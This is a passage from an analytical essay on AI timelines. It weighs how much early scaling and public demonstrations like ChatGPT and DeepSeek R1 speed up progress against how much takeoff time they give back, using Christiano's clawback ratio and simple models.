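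Growth was particularly strong after ChatGPT's launch, as John Dinsdale of the research firm SRG told CIO Dive, and industry analysts often credit ChatGPT with the boom. But comparing growth before and after the launch can't show what companies would have done without it. They already had plenty of money to invest. According to S&P Global (2026), S&P 500 companies held 3.3 times as much cash in 2021 as they spent on capital that year. That was three times the ratio at the peak of the dot-com boom, and companies have since used some of the cash for AI.

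Measures closer to AI development don't show an obvious jump. Training compute for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, and *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the performance of leading AI supercomputers has doubled every nine months. ChatGPT may have made little difference to either trend, or growth might have slowed without it, since each larger run needs more money than the last. In 2022, Epoch AI found suggestive evidence of slower growth among large models, although such results depend on the choice of models.

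### How competitors responded

Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, quickly declared a "code red" over ChatGPT and warned that it could endanger the future of search (Goldman, 2025). Microsoft added a chatbot to its search engine, Bing, in February 2023. The chatbot's erratic behavior became part of the argument about RLHF. Habryka thought it showed that cheaper training methods couldn't produce a usable product, while another participant thought Microsoft had simply trained the model badly.

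In earnings calls covering the end of 2023, executives at Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft all promised to spend more on AI infrastructure, according to S&P Global. But all three companies had been expanding for years. Since 2019, the net value of property and equipment had risen 164% at Microsoft and 183% at Amazon.

A later episode gives a better idea of how much time such a reaction can save. In late 2025 Google's Gemini 3 overtook OpenAI's models on several leaderboards, and Sam Altman declared his own code red. Sun (2025) reported that OpenAI had moved the release of GPT-5.2 from later in December to December 9. The model came out on December 11, so competition sped up its release by three weeks at most. The effect may have been smaller, because Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, told reporters that the model was not a direct result of the code red (Kahn, 2025, *OpenAI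 aims to silence concerns it is falling behind*).

An earlier release doesn't necessarily mean faster progress towards AGI. A competitor can cause a company to spend several weeks on its existing product instead of on research. During its code red, for example, OpenAI reportedly delayed work on AI agents and advertising to improve ChatGPT. Altman later said that Gemini 3 had hurt ChatGPT less than he feared, according to Windows Central's *Gemini 3 launch had less of an impact on ChatGPT*.

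Google's response to Anthropic's coding models in 2026 is a stronger case. Google DeepMind formed a team of researchers and engineers to improve its own coding models, and Capital Brief's *Google launches strike team to improve AI coding models* attributes this to pressure from Anthropic's releases. Google's co-founder Sergey Brin, who was directly involved, told staff in a leaked memo reported by Android Authority to catch up in "agentic execution" and turn Google's models into "primary developers". Google also planned to build models specifically for its own programmers. If those models speed up Google's AI research, Anthropic's releases will have sped up progress at a second company, but nobody outside Google can tell how soon it would have formed the team without that pressure.

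These episodes fit a pattern in which companies react most strongly when they fall behind. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that players in a two-player game also developed AI less safely when they fell behind, but it notes that direct evidence from real AI development is limited.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimates how much competition could shorten takeoff. In the model, three competing laboratories take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. They would take 69 months under a common rule that maximizes their joint payoff.

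The difference between Gan's 18 and 69 months comes from modeling assumptions, not from a measurement of rivalry. Gan took the 18 months from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, assumed that competing laboratories put half their compute into research, and set the strength of competition to produce that share. The 69 months requires an extreme policy. Compute doubles every six months in the model, so cutting the research share from 50% to 25% delays the end of takeoff only from 18 to 22 months. By Gan's formula, delaying it to 69 months would mean using about 0.06% of compute for research. A demonstration that drew in a fourth competitor would have a much smaller effect than the difference between 18 and 69 months suggests.

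Public demonstrations might even make restraint easier. In the model in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), a company that secretly breaks an agreement to go slowly can build a larger lead if its new capabilities stay hidden longer. Early releases reveal those capabilities sooner, so a competitor can respond before the lead becomes large.

### DeepSeek and the demand for chips

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that performed about as well as OpenAI's o1 on several tests and cost less than a tenth as much to use. Investors at first thought this meant AI would need fewer chips. Nvidia lost about $589 billion of market value on January 27, which *Punctuated Equilibria in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) calls the largest one-day loss in stock market history.

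Demand for chips did not fall. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026) reports that Nvidia's quarterly revenue grew from $44 billion in early 2025 to $82 billion a year later. People used more AI because it became cheaper, and reasoning models and agents needed more computation for each task. OpenAI, Google and Nvidia also released models that anyone could download, as DeepSeek had done.

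Chinese companies have also planned to spend heavily. Futurum Group's *AI Capex 2026* reports that Alibaba committed about $53 billion over three years to AI and cloud computing, and that ByteDance planned to invest about $23 billion in 2026. But Tencent's quarterly capital spending fell in late 2025, so competition didn't push every company to spend more.

Taboga compares R1 with Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026 at a price closer to that of leading American models. The S&P 500 fell 1.5% around each release. Nvidia fell 17% around R1 but 4.6% around Kimi K3, when the Chinese AI company Zhipu fell 35%. Taboga interprets R1 as news about the cost of making AI and Kimi K3 as news about another competitor. Companies also reported earnings in both periods, and the second overlapped with a renewed conflict between the United States and Iran. Taboga therefore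 doesn't treat the price changes as causal estimates, or even as upper limits on the effect.

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 a few days after Kimi K3 came out, and it went to the top of a leaderboard where Kimi K3 had ranked third. Training a leading model takes months, so Anthropic must have done most of the work before Kimi K3's release. Some commentators suspect that American laboratories hold back finished models until a rival releases one, though Taboga found no public evidence of this. If they do, a rival's release affects when the public gets a model much more than it affects when AGI arrives.

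Neither ChatGPT nor R1 depended on an unusually large training run. Habryka thought turning GPT-3.5 into ChatGPT took little compute, and R1 impressed investors because it seemed cheap. The reaction to a demonstration is therefore partly separate from the effect of scaling itself. A developer could scale up without showing anyone the result for a while, or attract a lot of money with a better product built on an existing model.

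Scale still matters, because an impressive product needs a capable model. Habryka guessed that the large increase in scale from GPT-2 to GPT-3 had affected total AI investment more than the move from GPT-3.5 to ChatGPT.

### Studies with a comparison group

To estimate a demonstration's causal effect, researchers need to estimate what would have happened without it. They often use difference in differences, which compares how much two groups changed after an event. *Impact of the Availability of ChatGPT on Software Development* (2024) describes one such study, which found that ChatGPT's launch raised returns on AI-related financial assets compared with unrelated ones.

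*AI as "Co-founder"* (2025) uses the same method to study new businesses. It compares areas where someone had filed an AI patent between 2010 and 2019 with areas where nobody had, before and after the end of 2022. If the two groups would otherwise have followed similar paths, the difference in how they changed is the extra effect of ChatGPT in areas that already had AI expertise.

But any effect that the two groups share cancels out in the comparison. If ChatGPT raised investment by 5% everywhere, the study would find no effect. The timeline depends on the total effect on investment, and we have no world without ChatGPT to compare ours with.

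Event studies of share prices measure changes in expected profits, not changes in total AI investment or the date of AGI. A company's shares can rise simply because investors expect it to take customers from a competitor. Event studies can also miss a delayed reaction. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) looks at returns around 29 major model releases, a much larger sample than two Chinese models, but it dates R1 to its release on January 20. Investors reacted about a week later, so a window of only a few days would miss most of the fall in Nvidia's shares.

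### People and new companies

Christiano suggested that the number of people entering the field might matter more than ChatGPT shortening the timeline by a few weeks. Habryka was also worried about this. He thought large companies such as Google and Microsoft were less careful than the existing AGI laboratories, and that regulation would be much harder once both were committed to AI.

AI hiring responded slowly to ChatGPT's release. In *Do AI Activity Indices Really Measure AI Activity?* (2026), the median AI hiring index across 27 countries was negative from 2021 to 2023. It rose to 6.8 in 2024, well over a year after the release, and to 8.0 in 2025. More venture capital in one year was associated with more AI hiring in the next, but the association disappeared when the analysis left out controls for country and year, and also when it compared industries. The association is therefore weak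 evidence that money brings people into the field.

New companies can take even longer to have an effect. xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI were all founded in 2023, but the rush to start AI laboratories began before ChatGPT, since Anthropic was founded in 2021. DeepSeek took about a year and a half to produce R1, and Moonshot more than three years to produce Kimi K3. An early 2023 estimate of how many weeks ChatGPT had shortened the timeline by could hardly include the work of companies that didn't yet exist.

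### Demonstrations that cause alarm

Demonstrations can also slow AI down. A participant in the 2023 discussion thought that a series of sudden breakthroughs might increase public support for regulation, and that Google and Microsoft might welcome rules that smaller competitors couldn't afford to follow.

Something like this happened in 2026, when models became very good at finding and exploiting software flaws. *New Model Releases From OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Meta* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) describes how the US government had Anthropic restrict access to two models on national security grounds. The government then asked OpenAI to limit the first release of GPT-5.6 to trusted partners while officials assessed the model. In August, *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (Siegler, 2026) compared the industry to a motor race under a caution flag, although no formal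 agreement required anyone to slow down.

So far the delays have been short. OpenAI and Anthropic have each paused some training, but only for weeks. Six companies signed a White House accord on AI safety in September, but Gan points out that it doesn't limit how fast they develop AI. Anthropic's delay of at least six weeks is longer than Christiano's estimate of how much ChatGPT shortened the timeline, though the delay applies to only one company.

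### When early scaling raises the growth rate

The indirect effects matter most if they raise the growth rate, not just the current level. In the example with one spare OOM, AGI is 8 OOMs away, takeoff spans the last 4, and everything except the spare OOM adds a total of 0.4 OOMs a year.

Suppose that using the spare OOM now also attracts enough money, competitors and researchers to raise background growth to 0.5 OOM a year. The spare OOM covers one of the first 4 OOMs, and background growth covers the other 3 in six years. Takeoff then lasts 4/0.5 = 8 years, from year 6 to year 14.

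If developers had saved the spare OOM for takeoff and background growth had stayed at 0.4, takeoff would have run from year 10 to year 17.5. Early scaling therefore costs four years before takeoff and adds only half a year to takeoff itself:

*r* = (8 − 7.5) / (10 − 6) = 0.125

Without the indirect effects, *r* was 1. If developers would never have used the spare OOM before AGI, takeoff would have lasted ten years without early scaling. Scaling early therefore shortens it by two years, and *r* is −0.5.

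Smaller increases in background growth do less damage. The next table compares each one with saving the spare OOM for takeoff:

| Background growth after early scaling | Takeoff starts | AGI arrives | *r* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 OOM a year | Year 7.5 | Year 17.5 | 1 |
| 0.42 OOM a year | Year 7.1 | Year 16.7 | 0.71 |
| 0.45 OOM a year | Year 6.7 | Year 15.6 | 0.42 |
| 0.50 OOM a year | Year 6 | Year 14 | 0.125 |
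| 0.60 OOM a year | Year 5 | Year 11.7 | −0.17 |

The smoothing benefit disappears once background growth reaches about 0.53 OOM a year, a third above its original rate. Peak growth is still lower than in a late sprint, which reaches 0.7 OOM a year. Early scaling could therefore still help a safety team that cares more about sudden jumps than about the length of takeoff.

Christiano's estimate of one to two weeks depends on the extra investment mainly raising the level of effective compute rather than its growth rate. In this example, a one-time 5% increase in effective compute brings AGI forward by less than three weeks. If the growth rate itself rises by 5%, from 0.40 to 0.42, AGI comes ten months sooner. Christiano acknowledged this uncertainty, writing that the answer depended on how much of the growth in investment came from AI's own success.

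A temporary surge falls between the two. If early scaling raises background growth by 0.1 OOM a year for only three years, it adds 0.3 OOM in total. Takeoff and AGI both come nine months sooner than without the surge. Takeoff still lasts ten years, and *r* is 0.77.

The increase of 0.12 OOM a year in the growth of hyperscaler spending is slightly larger than the 0.1 in the main example. If demonstrations caused a quarter of that increase, background growth would rise to 0.43 and *r* would be about 0.6. Another large training run today would probably attract less new money than that. In 2022 most investors didn't know what language models could do, but by late 2026 they were already investing heavily, and supply shortages limited how quickly more money could buy more compute.

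## Researchers' own estimates of the exchange rate

Nobody can measure the clawback ratio *r*, because it depends on what developers would otherwise do years from now. In 2023, Paul Christiano guessed that speeding up AI progress by one day through better language-model agents would slow later progress by about half a day. He was sympathetic to ratios anywhere from 0 to 0.9.

A language-model agent is a program that gives a language model a goal and lets it work through the steps, often using tools such as a web browser. ARC Evals, which later became METR, was testing such agents, and some people in AI safety worried that publishing the results would help developers build better ones. Christiano thought publishing would do less harm than it seemed. If developers were spending billions of dollars on larger models and only millions on agents, a little extra spending on agents could later improve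 AI a great deal. He compared such neglected areas to "dry tinder". He thought working on agents in 2023 would use up easy improvements that a richer industry would otherwise make very quickly.

He had given the same figure a few months earlier, in the discussion of Conjecture's post, but explained it differently. Making AI look a year more advanced today might bring AGI only half a year closer, because progress also depends on growing investment, better chips, newly trained researchers and companies that build products. Better AI speeds all of these up, but by less than a year.

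If takeoff starts a day earlier and AGI arrives half a day earlier, takeoff is half a day longer and *r* is 0.5. But Christiano said only that some of the one-day lead is lost "later", and part of that loss might happen before takeoff starts. Suppose the lead has shrunk to 0.7 days by the start of takeoff and 0.5 days by AGI. Takeoff is then only 0.2 days longer, and *r* is 0.2/0.7, or about 0.29.

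### Why half a day might be enough

Christiano also guessed that an extra day with very powerful AI systems would be worth about twice as much as a day in 2023, and in many cases much more. At twice the value, losing one early day and getting back half a day later breaks even. Across his range for *r*, the time regained for each early day lost would then be worth between zero and 1.8 early days.

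Christiano valued late time highly for research because safety researchers would be able to study real failures in systems much closer to the dangerous ones. He thought most of the safety community's work in 2023 was at most a tenth as valuable as work done near a catastrophe would be, though the average difference was smaller. On policy, he thought one extra day in 2023 was much better than two extra days a few years earlier, and he expected the value of a day to double several more times. After just two more doublings, gaining a quarter of a day late would make up for losing a full day in 2023.

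By then, AI systems will also do much of the thinking, which makes each day more productive. Christiano left this out because it also makes time at that stage harder to regain, and he thought the two effects canceled out.

Because the numbers come out exactly even, small changes of opinion can reverse the conclusion. Christiano wrote in the discussion of Conjecture's post that faster progress was probably net negative by then, but less bad than it would seem to people who ignored the time it gives back. Later that year he wrote that losing a day and getting back half a day would probably be a good trade, but he still thought extra investment in AI was harmful on balance. He was "ambivalent" about speeding up agents and tentatively thought it was positive, but he strongly discouraged anyone from doing it as a way to improve safety.

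### Why the average return is zero

Christiano added a rule that limits how much time early progress can give back. If everything that contributes to AI moves forward by one day, the world is where it would have been tomorrow, so AGI comes exactly one day sooner and no time is given back. The average return over all kinds of progress is therefore zero, and if some kinds have a positive return, others must have a negative one.

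A little algebra shows what sort of average this is. Let *w* be the share of today's progress that comes from one area, such as agents or chips. Let *e* be the number of days by which AGI comes sooner if that area alone is one day ahead. To speed up AI by a full day through that area alone, developers have to push it 1/*w* days ahead, which brings AGI *e*/*w* days closer:

days returned = 1 − *e*/*w*

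The shares *w* add up to one, and so do the effects *e* for small changes. The average return, weighted by *w*, is therefore zero. An area has a positive return if it contributes more to today's progress than to the date of AGI.

Christiano expected neglected areas to have positive returns because they can expand easily later. Areas that already get heavy investment can't, so he expected their returns to be negative. His estimates, including an earlier one for RLHF in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, were:

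| Kind of progress | Days returned for each day of acceleration |
|---|---|
| RLHF | More than half |
| Language-model agents | About 0.5, plausibly 0 to 0.9 |
| Software and AI-specific investment in general | Probably above 0 |
| Everything together | 0 |
| More or better computing hardware | Well below 0 |

The difference between the top and bottom of the table comes largely from lead times. If progress is slow because nobody has thought of a simple technique, somebody can fix that within months once the incentive is strong enough. A chip factory takes much longer to build, so one built early still provides an advantage years later.

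The rule matters for scaling because larger training runs draw on both kinds of progress. In recent years, about a quarter of the growth in the largest run has come from using a larger share of the world's chips and the rest from having more computing capacity. Suppose that software supplies half of all AI progress, as Davidson guessed, and larger runs the other half. Suppose also, for illustration, that software and a larger share of chips each return 0.3 days. Extra computing capacity must then return −0.5 days for the average to be zero, which means that a day gained from extra capacity brings AGI a day and a half closer.

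Scaling in the usual mix would return 0.25 × 0.3 − 0.75 × 0.5 = −0.3 days. On these numbers, ordinary scaling shortens the time both before and after takeoff begins. The return would be positive only if more than five-eighths of the growth came from existing chips.

This is compatible with Christiano's view that most AI investment in 2023 would give back some time. The rule averages over all progress, including processes that AI companies' money can't easily hurry, such as steady improvements in chip design. Most investment decisions can therefore have a positive return even though the average is zero. Christiano's example was laboratories buying up chips already on sale, which raises their share of the supply. When Altman sought funds for new chip production, however, he was proposing to speed up the one kind of progress whose return Christiano put well below zero.

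Another of Christiano's guesses provides a rough check on the figure for software. He thought AI capabilities research made up less than 30% of everything that brings AGI closer, with the rest coming from sources such as better chips, experience with products and newly trained people. If that research supplies half of today's progress but less than 30% of the effect on AGI's arrival date, each day of progress it adds returns more than 1 − 0.3/0.5 = 0.4 days. This fits his estimate of 0.5 for agents, though "capabilities research" and "software" aren't exactly the same thing, and one person's guesses would be expected to roughly agree anyway.

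### When faster progress became harmful

Christiano judged that speeding up AI switched from good to bad around GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020. He thought that if someone had built GPT-3 in 2010, AI might have reached its early 2023 level in about 2018. Developers would already have made the easy improvements and been doing larger training runs, so further scaling would have been slower. The world would also have had more time to respond, and researchers would have done more good safety work.

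These dates imply the same exchange rate as before. GPT-3 would have come ten years early and the systems of 2023 five years early, so half of the lost time would have been recovered. The gap between them would have been eight years instead of less than three.

Conjecture agreed that progress was once good and later became bad, but dated the change to GPT-2 or a similar event that made large language models the dominant approach. Christiano also thought it fairly likely that he would later change his mind. Good safety work might turn out to have started only once researchers had systems dangerous enough to study, in which case faster progress in 2023 would have been beneficial.

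In a more extreme thought experiment, Christiano imagined that humanity had trained GPT-4 in 2012 for $250 million, using a larger research community and a larger number of worse computers. He thought this would have reduced the risk from AI, for three reasons:

- Further progress would have been harder, and easier to regulate, because much larger budgets would have been very difficult to arrange and any other progress would have needed a lot of human labor.
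- AI would already have been using much more of the world's computing hardware, leaving less room to scale up.
- The hardware of the time could have run fewer copies of each system, so an intelligence explosion might have been several times slower.

Christiano didn't think the world had prepared enough for AI between 2012 and 2022 to make up for these advantages.

The claim about budgets looks weaker now. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic spends $250 million on compute in a little over two days. Investors who had seen GPT-4 in 2012 might have paid for much larger runs too, although the chip factories would have taken years to build. Meanwhile, chips would have kept improving for games and other uses. At the 28% annual improvement in Davidson's data, each dollar would have bought about 12 times as much computation by 2022. So having GPT-4 in 2012 would probably have made the next few years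 of scaling much slower, but the effect might have faded within a decade.

In his third reason, Christiano had in mind all the hardware available at the time, which would have been much less powerful in 2012. This need not contradict Riché's model, in which early spending leaves more copies ready to work, because Riché counted only copies on the training cluster.

Christiano did not extend the argument to 2023, when he expected further acceleration to do more harm than good. One reason was that society was by then putting much more effort into understanding and adapting to AI, which made time before takeoff more useful. The other was that developers were already on track to scale up by another five orders of magnitude "distressingly quickly".

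### Whether anyone would have used the overhang

The time lost by speeding up AI progress now is regained later only if developers would eventually have made the same progress anyway. Conjecture doubted that they would have, because it thought the current approach to AI was partly an accident of history. The field could have focused on systems that manipulate symbols and logical rules, or on splitting problems among small neural networks. In Conjecture's view, GPT-2 and GPT-3 made scaling fashionable, and without them AI might have developed very differently. Speeding up such an approach can produce progress that would otherwise never have happened, in which case the lost time is not regained.

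Christiano supported the opposite view with evidence about individual techniques, such as chain-of-thought prompting. He said people had independently discovered it several times within two months of GPT-3's release, and that OpenAI had discussed it before training the model. It didn't catch on at first because few people had access to GPT-3 and the technique didn't yet work very well. He thought the delay had almost no effect on timelines. Conjecture replied that once the technique spread, it made models more impressive, which attracted investment.

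Finding one technique several times doesn't show that the field had to adopt large language models. But this objection is weaker when applied to scaling now, because several companies are already committed to it. They will almost certainly keep building larger models, though they might never use most of their chips for a single training run.

Another participant in the discussion thought that closing an overhang was obviously good only if someone will almost certainly close it eventually and closing it early doesn't speed up anything else, for example by attracting investment or giving researchers longer to learn from the better systems. The participant imagined a button that makes half of all the remaining research happen at once, followed by a complete halt until the rest of the field would have caught up. AGI would still arrive on the same date, but people would have years longer to study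 more advanced systems.

Nobody has such a button, so the participant concluded that developers who couldn't be sure of both conditions shouldn't close the overhang. A critic replied that it would be strange to reject an action for having any bad effect at all, however large its benefits. The participant then retreated to the weaker claim that the benefit is usually much smaller than the loss of time, and the critic wanted an argument for that too.

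Christiano's estimate is an average over possible futures, so it doesn't require certainty. The second condition is more of a problem, because early progress attracts money and competitors, which can cancel the return entirely.

A commenter on Christiano's argument about agents was similarly concerned that what developers learn from building agents today could help them make better use of a more powerful model when it arrives. That would lower the return, although developers could probably learn the same lessons faster with a more powerful model.

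### What past advances suggest

The AI Impacts researcher who looked at past technologies compared two simple models of progress. In the first, technology follows an underlying trend that depends only on time, and each new product falls randomly above or below it. An unusually good product is therefore no evidence of how good later ones will be. If AI worked like this, the time gained by an early advance would be fully offset by slower progress afterward, and *r* would be one.

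In the second model, advances happen at random times, each improves the technology by a random proportion, and the improvements accumulate with no trend to return to. A large advance today makes every later milestone arrive earlier, and *r* is zero. The data fitted this model better, because progress after a large advance was about as fast as before it.

Even so, the researcher's best guess was that Christiano was right about AI. The researcher thought a third model, in which each field has a limited set of possible advances and uses them up, was closer to reality. Large advances would then leave less to find, but progress might not visibly slow until the field had used up much of the set. The team hadn't tested this model because progress in the team's data wasn't slowing down.

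Another explanation follows from Christiano's own rule. If the average return over all progress is zero, a broad collection of advances should show little slowdown on average, even if advances in neglected areas do slow later progress. A better test would sort the advances by how much money and effort each area received at the time. AI Impacts never published the work, partly because the researcher doubted it would change many minds.

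Christiano had also heard the opposite view, that accelerating AI now creates momentum that accelerates it even more later. He wrote that theory and the previous ten years of AI both pointed strongly the other way, but he did not set out the evidence. Progress has since sped up, and METR's time horizons now double about twice as fast as they did between 2019 and 2025. Christiano could still be right, because progress might have sped up even more if developers had invested less in 2023. But one might have expected progress to slow after several years of heavy investment.

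### Disagreement about the value of late time

*Slowing AI*, a post by Zach Stein-Perlman, also concludes that time shortly before dangerous systems arrive is more valuable than earlier time. By then it is clearer which problems matter, and laboratories can spend money on making the critical system safe once it exists. But Stein-Perlman says that how much more valuable late time is depends on the goal, and is unclear even for a particular goal. Some changes could also make late time less useful. For example, more people will be competing to influence AI, and events may move much faster.

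Stein-Perlman also argues that slowing AI now mostly doesn't use up the chance to slow it later. A government that introduces effective limits today is more likely to have similar limits in a few years. A pause could then add time both before and during takeoff, instead of trading one for the other. The main exception is that a leading laboratory can give up its advantage over competitors only once. A cap on the size of training runs, for instance, lets smaller laboratories catch up and leaves the leader less able to slow down later.

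In a debate about pauses, another writer gave more weight to total time and would have accepted a small overhang for a moderately longer timeline. The writer was more pessimistic than their opponent about making AI safe, but more optimistic that current safety research would be useful for powerful systems. That optimism about current research lowers the value of late time relative to early time.

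Christiano gave a related estimate when he argued that safety researchers shouldn't worry much about accidentally helping AI development. He guessed that speeding up capabilities by a month does about ten times as much harm as speeding up safety research by a month does good, because other useful preparation loses a month too. He thought the ratio had been much lower in the past, when little such preparation was happening, and expected it to rise as the world responded. This supports his view that time becomes more valuable, but it doesn't quantify the increase.

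### Estimates since 2023

Nobody seems to have published a new estimate of *r* in 2025 or 2026, or surveyed researchers about it. Christiano doesn't appear to have revised his either.

People still debate the original argument, though a recent dispute between Ngo and a critic produced no new estimate of the exchange rate. Ngo (2026), in *Economic efficiency often undermines sociopolitical autonomy*, cited Christiano's posts for the idea that preventing overhangs can largely offset the harm from speeding up AI. The critic called an earlier version of his summary misleading, and Ngo reworded it. The critic still objected to "offset", because Christiano had used the argument to show that certain safety research had a smaller side effect than people feared, and the research still needed some other benefit to be worthwhile.

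Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) models when to develop superintelligence if only the interests of people alive today count. The models include safety progress and the benefits people lose while they wait, and in many cases the best choice is to accept even a high risk of catastrophe. When to build superintelligence is a separate question from how much progress now would slow progress later.

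*Are short AI timelines really higher leverage*, from Forethought, estimates that the future is worth 30–50% more with medium timelines than with short ones, and 55–90% more than with long ones. Short timelines carry a greater risk that a few people seize power, while long ones give authoritarian governments more influence. On these figures, extra time before AGI is good only up to a point. But the estimates compare whole timelines, so they don't give the value of a day during takeoff relative to a day before it.

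Christiano's numbers are also hard to apply today. He chose agents as an especially favorable case because they were neglected in 2023. They no longer are, so by his reasoning their return should have fallen. Late 2026 is probably also much closer to the "late" time he had in mind, so the days lost to extra scaling now are worth more than in 2023. Both changes make speeding up AI look worse than it did in 2023, when his figures broke even.

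## Putting both effects on one scale

Christiano's guesses, 0.5 for *r* and 2 for *v*, exactly break even. If each year lost before takeoff counts as one unit, and the *r* years gained during takeoff are worth *v* units each, the general rule is:

net gain for each year lost = *rv* − 1

Early scaling is worthwhile if *rv* is greater than 1, which means that *v* has to exceed 1/*r*. The earlier example with one spare OOM gave three values of *r*:

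| What happens to the spare OOM | Years lost before takeoff | Years added to takeoff | *r* | *v* must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers would otherwise have used it during takeoff | 2.5 | 2.5 | 1 | 1 |
| The same, but early scaling also speeds up background growth | 4 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 8 |
| Developers would never have used it before AGI | 2.5 | 0 | 0 | No value is enough |

The net gain can also be written as *r*(*v* − 1) − (1 − *r*). For each year lost, *r* years move from before takeoff to during it and gain *v* − 1 units each. The other 1 − *r* years disappear because AGI arrives that much sooner. If *r* is 1, no time disappears, so there is a net gain if late time is even slightly more valuable than early time.

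The same rule applies in reverse to a pause. A commenter on *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* guessed that a pause gains six months now and loses three later, because better algorithms matter about as much as better chips. The pause is then worthwhile only if *v* is below 2. Another commenter on the post thought time during takeoff was ten times as valuable for alignment research. Somebody drafting a law might choose a very different number, and the formula doesn't show which number is right.

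If *r* and *v* are uncertain, multiplying their averages can mislead. Suppose two futures are equally likely. In one, a frightened government would sprint late, so *r* is 1, and late time is scarce, so *v* is 4. In the other, nobody would sprint, so *r* is 0, and *v* is 1. The averages are 0.5 and 2.5, which multiply to 1.25, but the average of *rv* is 2. Multiplying the averages undervalues early scaling here because early scaling helps most in the future where late time matters most.

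### Time at each level of capability

A single *v* gives every year of takeoff the same value, although AI that can do a fifth of cognitive work is much less dangerous than AI that can do nearly all of it. A more general measure gives each level of capability its own weight:

total value = sum over all levels of (weight of the level × years spent there)

The break-even formula is the special case with two levels, weighted 1 and *v*. With more levels, one can see where early scaling puts the time it saves. In the first row of the table above, AGI is 8 OOMs away and takeoff is the last 4. The 17.5 years before AGI divide up as follows:

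| OOMs above today's level | Years there if developers save the spare OOM for takeoff | Years there if they use it now | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2.33 | 5.8 | 3.3 | −2.5 |
| 2.33 to 4 | 4.2 | 4.2 | 0 |
| 4 to 6.33 (takeoff begins at 4) | 3.3 | 5.8 | +2.5 |
| 6.33 to 8 | 4.2 | 4.2 | 0 |

Early scaling takes two and a half years from the levels just above today's and adds them to the first part of takeoff. It adds no time to the last 1.67 OOMs before AGI, where many people would want it most.

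In the case where developers would have started the sprint only one OOM before AGI, *r* is just 0.43, less than half its value in the previous case. But all of the extra time, a little over a year, falls in the last OOM. If a year is worth 1 unit before takeoff, 1.5 in most of takeoff and 10 in the last OOM, early scaling gains about 1.25 units in the previous case and 8.2 in this one, more than six times as much.

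AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* values time in a similar way. It argues that advancing when there is a strong safety case leaves more time to use capable AIs for safety research and for improving institutions.

Adding up weighted years ignores that what people learn at one capability level carries over to the next. A safety team that has spent years on weak systems may get more out of a month with a strong one, so cutting the early years could lower the value of the late ones.

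### Where a sum of years goes wrong

AI Impacts asked how much better it is to make two years' worth of progress over two years than to make none for two years and then all of it at once. The break-even formula can't be used to answer this because it depends only on the length of takeoff. Suppose two takeoffs each cover 4 OOMs in four years, one at a steady 1 OOM a year and the other at half an OOM in each of the first three years and 2.5 in the last. If time spent in the four successive OOMs is weighted 1, 2, 4 and 8 per year, the steady takeoff scores 15 and the uneven one 9.2.

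If the weights rise with capability, the uneven takeoff scores lower only because its burst comes late. With equal weights, the two takeoffs tie. Someone who thinks bursts are bad in themselves needs to assume diminishing returns to time at each level, so that the first month with a new kind of system is worth more than the twelfth. For example, if value rises with the square root of the time spent on each OOM, the steady takeoff scores 4 and the uneven one 3.8, even with equal weights.

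Extra time may also be useless until there is enough of it. If a law takes 18 months to pass, lengthening takeoff from 8 months to 14 doesn't leave enough time to pass it, but lengthening takeoff from 14 months to 20 does. Carlsmith argues in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* that humanity fails if at any stage it lacks the time to make sure the next stage's AIs won't destroy it. On that view, extra time at one stage can't make up for a shortage at another, so a weighted sum is the wrong kind of measure.

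Uncertainty about how much time is needed makes this less of a problem. Suppose the time needed is equally likely to be anywhere from one to five years. Each extra month within that range then raises the chance of being ready by about two percentage points, and a month outside it adds nothing. So *v* depends on how long takeoff would have lasted anyway. Stretching takeoff from 24 months to 27 raises the chance of being ready by about six points, while stretching it from six months to nine doesn't raise it at all.

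A longer takeoff might also change what governments do. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, expects policymakers to try to slow AI at some point, either because harmful incidents keep happening or because the speed of progress itself alarms them. Let Δ*p* be the change in the chance of a coordinated slowdown for each year lost before takeoff, and *L* the slowdown's length in years. If the slowdown happens during takeoff, early scaling is worthwhile when

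*rv* + Δ*p* × *L* × *v* > 1

With *r* at 0.5 and *v* at 1.5, the first term is only 0.75. If the longer takeoff produces more warning signs and raises the chance of a one-year slowdown by 20 percentage points, the total rises to 1.05 and the trade is barely worthwhile. But a sudden jump might frighten governments more than steady progress would, in which case Δ*p* could be −0.2 and the total would fall to 0.45.

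The last difficulty is accounting for progress after AGI. If developers would otherwise never have used the spare OOM, early scaling leaves one more OOM of other progress still to come when AGI arrives. A sum that stops at AGI omits the danger from that progress. The sum can include levels above AGI, but AI may pass through them so quickly that the few days spent there would need an enormous weight to matter.

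In Riché's results, if growth stays at its peak for one whole order of magnitude, extra spending before takeoff cuts the time that order of magnitude takes from 15 days to seven. Losing those eight days is as bad as losing a year before takeoff only if each of them is worth about 45 times as much as a day before takeoff. That ratio isn't absurd if most of the danger falls in those days, but no data could confirm it.

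This conversion works for a single OOM. Turning Riché's peak rates into a length for the whole explosive phase takes more assumptions, because the same peak can belong to a short phase or a long one. The pools in *An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research* shrink exponentially and never quite run out, so one has to choose an endpoint, such as the moment when 90% is gone. For a single pool of *R* OOMs, used at a rate *c*:

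peak growth = *cR*

time to use up 90% = (ln 10)/*c* ≈ 2.3/*c*

A peak of 24 OOMs a year, as in Riché's baseline, could come from a pool of 8 OOMs with *c* at 3 or from a pool of 24 OOMs with *c* at 1. The first pool would be 90% used up in about nine months, and the second in 2.3 years. A higher peak shortens the phase if it comes from more AI researchers, but not if it comes from a larger pool. Even a full conversion would cover only one side of the trade, since Riché notes that the model leaves out the time lost before takeoff.

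### Probability of catastrophe

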